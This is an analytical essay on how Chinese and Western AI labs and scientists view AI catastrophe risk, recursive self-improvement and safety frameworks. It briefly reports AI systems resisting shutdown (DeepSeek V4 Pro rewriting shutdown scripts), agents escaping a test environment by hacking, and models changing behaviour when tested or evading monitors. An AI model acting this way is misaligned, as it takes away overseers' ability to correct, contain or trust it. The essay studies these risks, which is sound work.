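Full self-training means AI takes over the engineers' work in building the next model. It would write the code, produce the data, start the training and use the results to design the next experiment. One method is self-play, in which a model sets problems and solves them while another model marks the answers. This works best in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and games.

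字母榜 argues that these abilities make the fourth priority necessary. A system that works for weeks can keep repeating a mistake, and agents that work together can reinforce each other's errors. Even the developers of a self-trained model may not understand how it makes decisions.

Tang proposed two remedies. The first was to build ethics, social norms and the law into a model's training, instead of adding filters for forbidden words afterwards. This could make models safer, but "social norms" and "the law" would presumably include the political rules that Colville described. The second was mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce a given decision. This is a sensible priority for someone worried about loss of control, because a reliable way to look inside models would help with those that behave differently when they detect a test.

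According to 字母榜, Tang planned to devote resources on the scale of ten billion, presumably yuan, to interpretability. If so, that would be about a third of the HK$31.4 billion that Zhipu raised from investors two days before the letter. This would be a very large commitment for a safety programme, but a letter to staff does not oblige the company to spend anything. OpenAI reportedly failed to keep even its public promise to its superalignment team.

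Zhipu has been more definite about self-improvement. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that the company raised another 33.5 billion yuan in September and told investors that 60% of it, about 20 billion yuan, would go towards recursive self-improvement. That is twice the figure for interpretability.

Less than a year after Zhang supported a ban on superintelligence, his company was raising money for one of the most direct routes to it. The two positions are compatible if Zhipu plans to stop at AGI. But a lab whose models train their successors may find it hard to tell when it has reached AGI, and Zhipu has not said how it would know.

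### Tang's case for openness

Tang also argued that frontier AI should stay open to everyone. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that he wrote in an internal memo, which Bloomberg saw, that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so his claim could cover anything from hacking to loss of control.

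He has a point about oversight. Outsiders can study an open-weight model's internal workings, which they usually cannot do with a closed one, and interpretability research depends on that access. Openness also makes it harder for one company to control the technology, as OpenAI originally feared Google would.

According to 字母榜, Amodei objects that the developer of an open model cannot see who is using it, withdraw access or repair it after release. Zhipu's success makes this objection more pressing. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026 for anyone to download, matched Anthropic's much more restricted Mythos on some tests of finding software flaws. Defenders can use such a model to find and fix flaws in their own software, so openness may well help them against hackers. Openness offers less protection if the model itself turns out to have dangerous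 aims.

Tang's view that availability is safe also suits his business, which competes on price and availability. Ali Ghodsi, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had more than 3,000 of his engineers try GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the same work. The results were similar, but GLM-5.2 cost $1.28 per task and Opus $1.94. But officials in Beijing were considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models at the time, so Tang was not simply repeating the government's position.

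### Zhipu's "smallest loop"

On 17 September, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Tang announced that one of Zhipu's models, GLM-5.3-Flash, had helped improve the system it runs on. In two weeks, the model had roughly tripled the work the system could handle. The system uses more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, whose software is immature and poorly documented.

Tang explained that AI agents get stuck more often because they cannot work out why a change has made things worse than because they cannot write code, which is rarely the problem. A 20% slowdown alone does not show which part of the system to fix, and each full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore gave the agents quick, specific checks of whether a calculation was right, where the time was going and which option worked best under which conditions. In one case, an agent traced a delay across two programming languages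 and found a lock that the software never released. The repair cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%.

He wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, "but the smallest loop already exists", in which the model improves the system that serves it. People still set the goals, design the checks and review every high-risk change. The loop does not meet Favaro and Clark's stricter definition of recursive self-improvement because people are so involved in it.

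Zhipu plans to remove more of the human work by training each generation of GLM in environments that the previous generation has built, on data that models have largely produced and checked. People would still inspect samples, but human oversight would depend more on those samples as models ran more of the process. If a model had learned an undesirable behavior, it might pass that behavior on through thousands of examples that no person reads.

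Tang seems to recognise the problem. In November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considered recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and thought it could create new risks for human oversight. This concern is much closer to the Western argument about loss of control than anything in Liang's talk to investors, though Liang wanted the same kind of self-improving models. Tang did not conclude that anyone should slow down.

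### Why Zhipu became more concerned

Zhipu was not founded out of concern about AI safety. Tang did not mention fear among the reasons for starting the company, and it signed the Seoul commitments about five years after its founding.

The natural explanation is that the danger became easier to see as the models improved. In 2024 Zhipu signed general promises that other people had drafted, but by 2026 Tang was talking specifically about the risks of the self-training that his own engineers were building. Someone who watches a model rewrite the software it runs on can easily see that a later model might do so without permission.

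But DeepSeek's models improved over the same years, and that was not enough to make Liang talk about danger. In May 2026 he could describe self-improving AI for hours without mentioning it. Zhipu also had more contact with people who worried about AI's dangers. Colville notes that it regularly sends representatives to international meetings on AI safety, and Andrew Yao, who signed the same statement as Zhang, works at the university where Zhipu began. Conferences and colleagues may have given Zhipu some of the concern about safety that Legg had earlier brought to DeepMind. Its need for foreign customers and investors could also have led its leaders to talk about safety, whether or not their beliefs changed.

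Zhipu's leaders are therefore some evidence for the weak version of the claim that expecting AGI leads to fear, since they expected AGI and later expressed concern. But because the concern came later, other influences may have contributed to it.

### How Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance came to build frontier models

Tencent started in Shenzhen in 1998 as a maker of messaging software and became one of the world's largest games companies. It opened an AI laboratory in 2016 and released its first large language model, Hunyuan, in September 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT. Tencent was defending and improving products that hundreds of millions of people already used, and it could pay for the research without having to persuade investors that AGI was possible.

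Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, described the attraction of working for such a company on a panel in January 2026, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He gave the example of a user who asks what to eat today. A model can give a far more useful answer if it has information about the weather, the neighbourhood and what the user's spouse likes, whereas a cleverer model will not answer much better than last year's. WeChat has that kind of information. Tencent can also learn from the daily work of its thousands of programmers, while a start-up might have to pay people to invent examples.

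Alibaba and ByteDance also came to AI from internet businesses. Alibaba began in online shopping and now also sells cloud computing, and many of its cloud customers use its Qwen models. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, said in January 2026 that the team had begun publishing models in August 2023 largely through chance and circumstance. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, and said the ultimate aim was a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people in every respect. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, built its business on software that predicts what each person wants to watch. It set up its Seed research team in 2023 to look for new approaches to general intelligence.

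Wu's speech is a clear exception to jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies expect AGI but not superintelligence.

### Yao Shunyu on AGI and self-improvement

Yao studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, where he helped develop ReAct, an influential method for making language models alternate between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. He worked on agents at OpenAI before joining Tencent in 2025. 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) reports that he told a Tencent conference in June 2026 that he wanted to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI. He wanted it to give equal attention to basic model training, products, and research on new methods. He had chosen Tencent mainly for its culture, because its managers were frank about what was going badly and relied more on trust than on numerical targets.

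Critics thought Tencent was slow, and Yao agreed that it had taken detours. But *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026) reports that he expected new opportunities to keep appearing after ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. He thought AI researchers already had a hammer that would work on almost any nail, and the difficulty now was finding good problems. His patience would make little sense if the first lab to reach AGI could gain a decisive advantage, as Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence*. Yao seems to expect a technology more like the personal computer, which many companies built on for decades.

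He is equally relaxed about self-improvement. On the January panel he said that models were already beginning to learn by themselves, more gradually than suddenly. His examples were ChatGPT adapting to its users and Claude writing 95% of the code for its own project. He thought the real bottleneck was imagination, since nobody had defined what a self-learning system should achieve. It might be a trading program that always makes money, or a system that solves an old scientific mystery. By November he was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

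Yao, like Liang, expects gradual change, and both men seem calm. But gradual change can also lead people to hand over control a little at a time, without any single step that seems worth refusing. Yao's own example suggests how this can happen, because if Claude writes nearly all the code for Claude Code, its human engineers have already stopped doing most of the work themselves, for good practical reasons.

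### The release of Hy4

On 28 August, Tencent (2026) published a preview of Hy4, its newest large language model, which has 770 billion parameters. The full version followed on 4 November. It can operate a computer by itself, through both typed commands and windows and menus. Tencent also announced that Hy4 was moving into "the next stage" of recursive self-improvement. It said that the model, using software that lets it carry out long tasks, had improved the systems for training smaller models of the same design. This is similar to Zhipu's loop, and both are some way from an AI that builds its own successor.

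Tencent's main safety measure was to filter hacking material out of the training data. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), it removed material on writing attack code, reverse-engineering software and breaking into systems, but kept material on defence. The company said it recognised the potential risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities.

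Removing dangerous material suits an open-weight model better than guardrails do, because a user cannot easily recover knowledge that the model never learned. A determined user could still train the model in the missing skills, but that takes more effort and expertise than removing guardrails. The removal also makes the model less useful to security professionals, who break into systems for legitimate reasons. So Tencent gave something up, though probably not much for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

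Reuters described such limits as a way to prevent loss of control. They mostly address misuse by people, but the two dangers overlap. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July by hacking, which would have been harder for a model with weaker hacking skills. However, the limits do not address whether a model would try to escape.

jacquesthibs also mentions work on the model by Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tested one of DeepSeek's models, and by other outsiders. Outside safety tests are more informative than a company's own, especially if the company cannot suppress the results. DeepSeek accepted that condition when it paid Concordia AI. Tencent's promise to publish a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, is useful but asks less of the company, because Tencent decides what goes into it.

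### Do staff bring their concerns with them?

Yao is the obvious case to examine because he moved from OpenAI, whose founders had written about extinction, to Tencent, whose founders wrote messaging software. In his public remarks in January and June, he talked about products, chips, patience and China's shortage of people willing to take risks on new research, and did not present self-improvement as a danger. Tencent tightened its safety measures while he led its research, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also tightened theirs, and their chief scientists had not come from OpenAI.

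Yao's calm is not surprising in a former OpenAI employee, because most people at OpenAI are probably not campaigners either. About 3.3% of its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to an estimate that thezvi quotes. Many worried people did not sign, but the figure suggests that someone's former employer reveals little about how worried they are. People who leave for a Chinese internet company may also be less worried than those who stay, or than those who left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

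The OpenAI that Yao knew also differed from the one its founders started in 2015. By the time he worked there, it had thousands of employees and a very popular product, and its superalignment team no longer existed. A researcher could spend a year or two building agents without much contact with the people who feared them.

Lin, who had made his career at Alibaba, voiced the more direct worry on the January panel. He wanted models that could act without a person prompting them, but he thought their actions posed a bigger risk than offensive or false text, and gave the example of a model throwing a bomb into a conference hall. He compared making such models safe to bringing up a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He then called self-learning AI that acts on its own a critical next step.

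## Meta and Mistral, Western labs founded without the risk community

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Tencent differ from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic both in being Chinese and in having had no founders from the risk community. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and Mistral, a French start-up, help to separate these differences because they are Western but also began without the risk community. Some of their leaders openly dismissed that community's fears, so a lab evidently does not have to be Chinese to be calm about AI.

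Meta adopted superintelligence as its goal in 2025. Comparing its record before and after that change can also help show whether a company worries more about AI's risks once it expects more from the technology.

### LeCun's case against the fear

Facebook opened its AI research lab in December 2013. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun, a professor at New York University, had pioneered a type of neural network that recognises images. He later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun did not share the alarm that both expressed publicly in 2023, after they decided that human-level AI could be much closer than they had thought.

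LeCun expected machines to match people eventually, but not through larger language models. One of his reasons was the amount of data children take in through sight. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total. A large language model in early 2024 learned from about a fiftieth as much data, all of it text. He concluded that such models would lack a child's grasp of the physical world. One difficulty with this argument is that blind children also grow up intelligent.

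He also argued that errors build up. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of sending the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has almost none. But models that reason before answering can notice their mistakes and correct them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. LeCun may still be right that other methods would learn about the physical world more efficiently, but accumulating errors are no longer a good reason to think AGI is far away.

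His argument about takeover is stronger because it does not depend on timing. He thinks people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, and has pointed out that the smartest people often do not want to be in charge. In his view, humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species, and engineers do not need to build it into a machine.

In an online debate in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off. LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the robot's goals, and would have to be extraordinarily stupid not to. He later proposed AI that plans by scoring possible actions and looking for the best one, with harmful actions scored poorly. Such a system would follow its guardrails by design, unlike a language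 model, which only learns a tendency to behave well.

This is a serious proposal, but somebody would still have to define harm precisely enough for a machine to measure it, and the leading labs, including Meta, do not build their main products this way. Tests of existing models support Russell's point. DeepSeek's V4 Pro often rewrote shutdown scripts, although nobody had tried to make it preserve itself.

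LeCun liked to compare AI with jet engines, which engineers made very reliable through decades of refinement after the first ones flew. The comparison holds if AI fails in small ways before it can fail in large ones, since people may not get a second attempt after a large failure. LeCun expected small failures to come first because he thought progress would be gradual. Liang at DeepSeek and Yao at Tencent also expect gradual progress.

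LeCun was more worried that a few companies might control everyone's access to information. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would bring this about. His remedy was open-weight models, and Meta's Llama family became the best known in the West.

### Meta adopts superintelligence as its goal

Zuckerberg also used to dismiss the fear, and in 2017 he called people who talked about AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". By January 2024 he wanted Meta to build general intelligence and hoped to make it openly available. The company's ambitions had therefore begun to grow well before 2025, while its best-known scientist remained a sceptic.

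In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta also made offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic. LeCun left at the end of the year to start a company based on his own approach.

Zuckerberg explained the new goal that July in a memo, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that he wanted everyone to have an AI that understood their goals. He also wrote that it would "raise novel safety concerns", which he didn't specify, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reports that he played down the change on an earnings call the same day,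 where he also wondered whether sharing very large models would mainly help competitors.

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new lab, in April 2026 without public weights. *Life After Llama* describes Meta as preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Closed weights make a model harder to misuse and harder for rivals to copy. Zuckerberg had mentioned both concerns, so the decision is weak evidence of how much he feared a catastrophe.

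### Two versions of a safety framework

Meta's safety rules are more informative than the memo, because the company had to specify which dangers it would test for. Meta (2025) published the first version that February, four months before the Scale AI deal. The Seoul commitments required the document, as Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) pointed out, so publishing it was weak evidence of new concern. The document covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, leaving out loss of control. Meta wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks".

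In April 2026, Meta added loss of control to the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The term covers cases in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta watches for two earlier failures that could lead to loss of control. It might become unable to judge a model's safety before release or to monitor the model afterwards.

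The tests have two stages. Meta first checks, for example, whether a model can consistently complete programming tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or carry out a second, conflicting task without neglecting its main one. If it can, Meta runs harder tests, which might check whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or recognise a test and change its behaviour without the monitors noticing.

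The risk community had worried about these dangers for years, but Meta's example pass marks are lenient. Meta would accept a score of 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and as high as 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents.

Meta also replaced "stop development", its rule for the most dangerous models, with "develop with mitigations". The practical difference is fairly small, because the old rule let work resume once Meta had found adequate protections, and the new one forbids further development until they are in place. The new version is stricter about which models count, since a model used to reach the top level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now a substantial contribution during development is enough. However, the chief AI officer, Wang, who also leads the lab that builds the models, can approve a release himself.

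The rules on loss of control do not seem to have stopped any release so far. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose such risks. In July, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 "moderate or lower" for loss of control, though the model was rated "high risk" elsewhere before Meta added safeguards.

### Zuckerberg trusts the market, and Wang sounds the alarm

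When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Zuckerberg replied in a post that labs already had good reasons to be careful. He argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so companies have "a strong natural incentive" to align them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that he expected legal liability to discourage harm. He also wanted labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

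His argument works for faults that customers can see. An agent that ignores instructions will lose customers, but one that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would sell well up to that point. Liability has a similar gap, because a company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its value.

Zuckerberg had better evidence in Meta's own conduct. He said the company had delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to make it safe and secure. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store when it came out, so the delay probably cost Meta a good deal of business. But an agent that acts on people's behalf could easily harm its users and embarrass the company, so Meta had reason to wait even if nobody there feared a catastrophe.

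Wang was much more alarmed. On 22 November, in response to Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, he posted that "superintelligence is arriving". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang expected models to be able to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), over machines 1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field.

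He also criticised people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. After a public outcry, he cited the Muse delay and Zuckerberg's position on computing power as evidence that leaders could choose another path. Meanwhile, Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Zuckerberg had again rejected a coordinated slowdown in October.

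### Why concern rose at Meta

Meta's concern about AI grew after its expectations rose. In February 2025 the company worried about people misusing AI, and by November 2026 its AI chief was warning that humanity could lose control. One would expect this pattern if belief in AGI leads to fear.

But Wang was worried before he joined Meta. In March 2025 he co-wrote a paper on superintelligence and national security that discussed loss of control. One of his co-authors was Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the risk community. Meta's new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI. Some of Meta's testing methods also came with the new staff. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which the university developed with Scale AI.

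Meta's longtime leaders changed less. LeCun left with his views unchanged. Zuckerberg came to expect superintelligence and grew somewhat more cautious, but he still trusted companies to manage the danger. Meta seems to have become more worried mostly by hiring worried people. Its new goal of building superintelligence contributed indirectly, because a company with that goal will recruit from labs where such worry is common.

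A California law probably best explains the new framework. The law, passed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, including models that evade human control. Meta's framework uses the same computing threshold as the law, 10^26 operations, and has similar provisions on whistleblowers and on reporting internal risks to the authorities. Meta had shown little interest in such rules that July, when it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But no law required Wang to warn the public in November.

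OpenAI's escaped agents cannot explain the framework either, because that incident came three months later. It may have made Wang's warning seem more urgent.

### Mistral and the "science fiction" of extreme risk

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mensch had worked at DeepMind, and the other two had helped build Meta's first Llama model. Their early investors included Eric Schmidt, who had also backed Anthropic. Mistral became known for small, efficient open-weight models and marketed itself to European companies and governments as an alternative to American suppliers.

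Mensch had spent more than two years at a lab whose co-founder warned job applicants about AI risk, but he did not come to share that fear. In April 2024 Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that as a strong atheist he did not believe in AGI. The quip is a weak argument, since engineers can measure whether a machine does more of what people can do. His more serious objection is that AGI is a badly defined goal that distracts from useful products. In January 2026 he told students at his old university that AI was a bit like an electrician's work, because it turned "megawatts into intelligence", according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, Acting As a Big Brother* (2026).

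The following month he dismissed extreme risks as "still science fiction" and called his American rivals' warnings about them largely a deliberate diversion. He thought the real danger was that a few companies' chatbots could shape what people think and how they vote. Voters should take that fear seriously whatever they think about extinction, but it does not make extreme risks fictional. A European company that sells independence from American AI also benefits from portraying American companies as the danger.

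Mistral's record on regulation is mixed. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of its AI Act for two years. That same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU code that Meta rejected, which asks developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them. A company can sign rules like these to reassure its customers without sharing the fear behind them. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments, but in late 2025 it was still not among the 12 developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

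### How they compare with the Chinese labs

Meta and Mistral started from research and products, much as Zhipu and Tencent did. LeCun and Mensch, like Liang, feared that a few companies would monopolise AI, and all three saw open models as a remedy. Meta and DeepSeek both adopted written policies on loss of control after regulators had begun to ask for them.

The Western sceptics LeCun and Mensch argued publicly that worry about AI risk was mistaken, so their calm is easier to interpret than the silence of Liang, who may have been worried privately. But Mensch doubts AGI, so he isn't evidence that someone can expect it without fearing it. Liang is better evidence of this, as is Zuckerberg, who expects superintelligence and thinks customers and courts will keep it safe.

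Meta and Tencent both hired someone from outside to lead their AI research. Wang was already concerned about AI risk when he joined Meta, but Yao, who came to Tencent from OpenAI, has shown little sign of such concern. The Western companies were not always more cautious than the Chinese ones. Zhipu's chief executive signed a call to ban superintelligence three months after Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build it.

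## People in China who worry about AI catastrophe

Before Zhipu or DeepSeek existed, some Chinese scientists were writing about machines that might surpass humanity, so it is only partly true that China had no risk community. When Zhipu started in 2019, these scientists had no organisation or donors behind them. By July 2023, when DeepSeek became a company, Beijing had a small AI safety group, and several scientists had signed international warnings. China's national safety association and the plainest official warnings came later.

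### Warnings before ChatGPT

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to building one, and thought it could run without rest, cooperate with any number of copies and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people and would help them overcome their physical limits, but he added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Huang was mostly hopeful about self-improving machines, whereas Altman, writing the same year, was frightened of them.

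He had become more concerned by 2021, when he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of AGI. They worried that nobody could interpret the models, that algorithms and hardware were unreliable, and that a system might develop a "consciousness" people could not control. Western researchers had drawn up similar lists. Logogram found the proposed remedies muddled. For example, the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms, which try many variants and keep the best, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. But it then calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only simulating a whole human brain would work.

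Huang has been both president and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the state-backed institute where Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, led work on the Wu Dao 2.0 model. Huang had written about superintelligence and its dangers, so Tang's work there gave Zhipu a closer link to the fear of AI than DeepSeek had, although BAAI has not produced much safety research.

Zhang Bo, who helped set up AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, was worried about a more immediate loss of control. In a 2022 speech, shortly before ChatGPT came out, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control" while they were still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and he thought fraud using fake videos was already a serious danger. He has also said that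 people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

### Scientists speak out from 2023

The warnings became more public in 2023. In March, Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May, Chinese and Western academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

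*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the May statement and warned the UN Security Council that year about possible extinction. It also quotes Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who later backed a ban on superintelligence. Yao was blunter than most Western lab leaders have been, telling a conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

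Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety, with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's AI institute AIR. AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford in October 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026. The scientists published a joint statement on risks to humanity after each of the early meetings. In London they focused on misuse and warned that within a year people with limited technical skills might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that once required a state.

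Most of the remarks Logogram collected come from Chinese-language platforms, and many are from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so the scientists probably weren't making them to impress foreigners, though a Chinese scientist might sign such statements to gain standing abroad. Some of what they say may also follow an official line, since they work under political constraints. But their warnings about losing control of AI are probably sincere, because they began making them before the government had a clear position on the subject.

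The scientists disagree about slowing down. By 2025 Huang preferred to speed up work on defences, saying that nobody should blunt a spear for being too sharp when they could build a stronger shield. Zeng disagreed in an interview with the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), saying he would rather slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than rush humanity into an irreversible disaster. He thought today's method of training AI on human feedback would probably fail with a superintelligence, and he hoped such a system could develop empathy and moral intuitions of its own. The interview's English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), ran that February under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Seven months later, Chinese state media were attacking Americans who wanted to slow down.

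### Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI in Beijing around 2020, is the clearest personal link between the Western risk community and China. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse said he became interested in AI at Tsinghua and then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

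Tse had visited many of the same places as the people who started Western labs, but he founded a safety consultancy, Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise. It helps write national standards, advises companies on safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. It can also earn money from AI labs, as it did when DeepSeek paid it to test V4 Pro.

In April 2023, three months before DeepSeek became a separate company, a LessWrong user in China gave a bleak account of the field in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023). Lao Mein called Anyuan, Concordia's Chinese name, the only significant AI safety group and said it worked only on recruiting people into the field. Lao Mein also wrote that just one group was doing technical work on alignment, and that its founder was paying for everything himself because he could not navigate the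 Western nonprofit funding system. Online forums about effective altruism and AI safety in China reportedly consisted mostly of foreigners and people who lived elsewhere. This is one person's view, and one reader complained that the post offered almost no evidence, but it is consistent with the absence of any large Chinese donor from the founding of the labs.

The field grew quickly after that. By 2025 Concordia had counted about 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety. One of the strongest is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute led by Zhou Bowen, who spent more than a decade at IBM. Zhou says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about safety more recently. In 2024 he proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at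 45 degrees. The idea is hard to apply because there is no common unit for measuring the two.

In 2025 his laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, and a companion report gave test results for more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. This is solid work, and Logogram credits the laboratory with much of China's best research on dangerous capabilities. The laboratory's attempt at a safer model was less novel. Zhou wants developers to design safety into a model instead of adding it afterwards, but SafeWork-R1, the main example, was trained much like other advanced language models.

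### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, and Chinese experts soon wanted one of their own. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under China's industry ministry. Yao and Zeng helped build it, along with Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister.

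The association's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. At its launch it proposed that scientists and governments agree on red lines, and on early warnings for AI that might threaten humanity's existence. France and India had opened similar bodies the month before without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control, so the Chinese association expressed more concern about this risk than they did.

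But the Chinese association has little power. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. The Chinese association did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name, but after it in its Chinese name.

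Singer and colleagues think the association's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports the association mainly to have a say in international talks. If so, the association gives worried scientists a platform but no authority over any Chinese lab.

### Western warnings in Chinese

Chinese engineers can learn about these fears without an association. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 Chinese articles and posts about four American texts that predict superintelligence within a few years. The texts included Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. Each of these two probably had more than a million Chinese readers. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer website, compared humanity to passengers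 in the back of a car who are discussing where to eat when the front has gone over a cliff.

Most of the coverage conveyed the technology's dangers faithfully but was cautious about politics. Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four texts, but only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned it. The figure was 60% for pieces on *AI 2027* and 18% for those on Amodei's essay. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translation referred to the Party as "large state entities". Editors probably made these changes themselves, since the original texts were freely available in China.

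The cuts in the translation make Amodei's argument easier for Chinese readers to accept. They see that a scientist is worried about AI, but may not learn that he also considers their government one of the dangers and wants to restrict its access to chips. The cut version could therefore spread concern about loss of control more effectively than a full translation would.

However, people can read about a fear without sharing it, and 85% of the pieces took no position. The four texts also appeared after DeepSeek was founded, so they could not have influenced why Liang started it. But they make it hard to believe that staff at Chinese labs in 2026 had never come across the argument.

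### What the Chinese state fears

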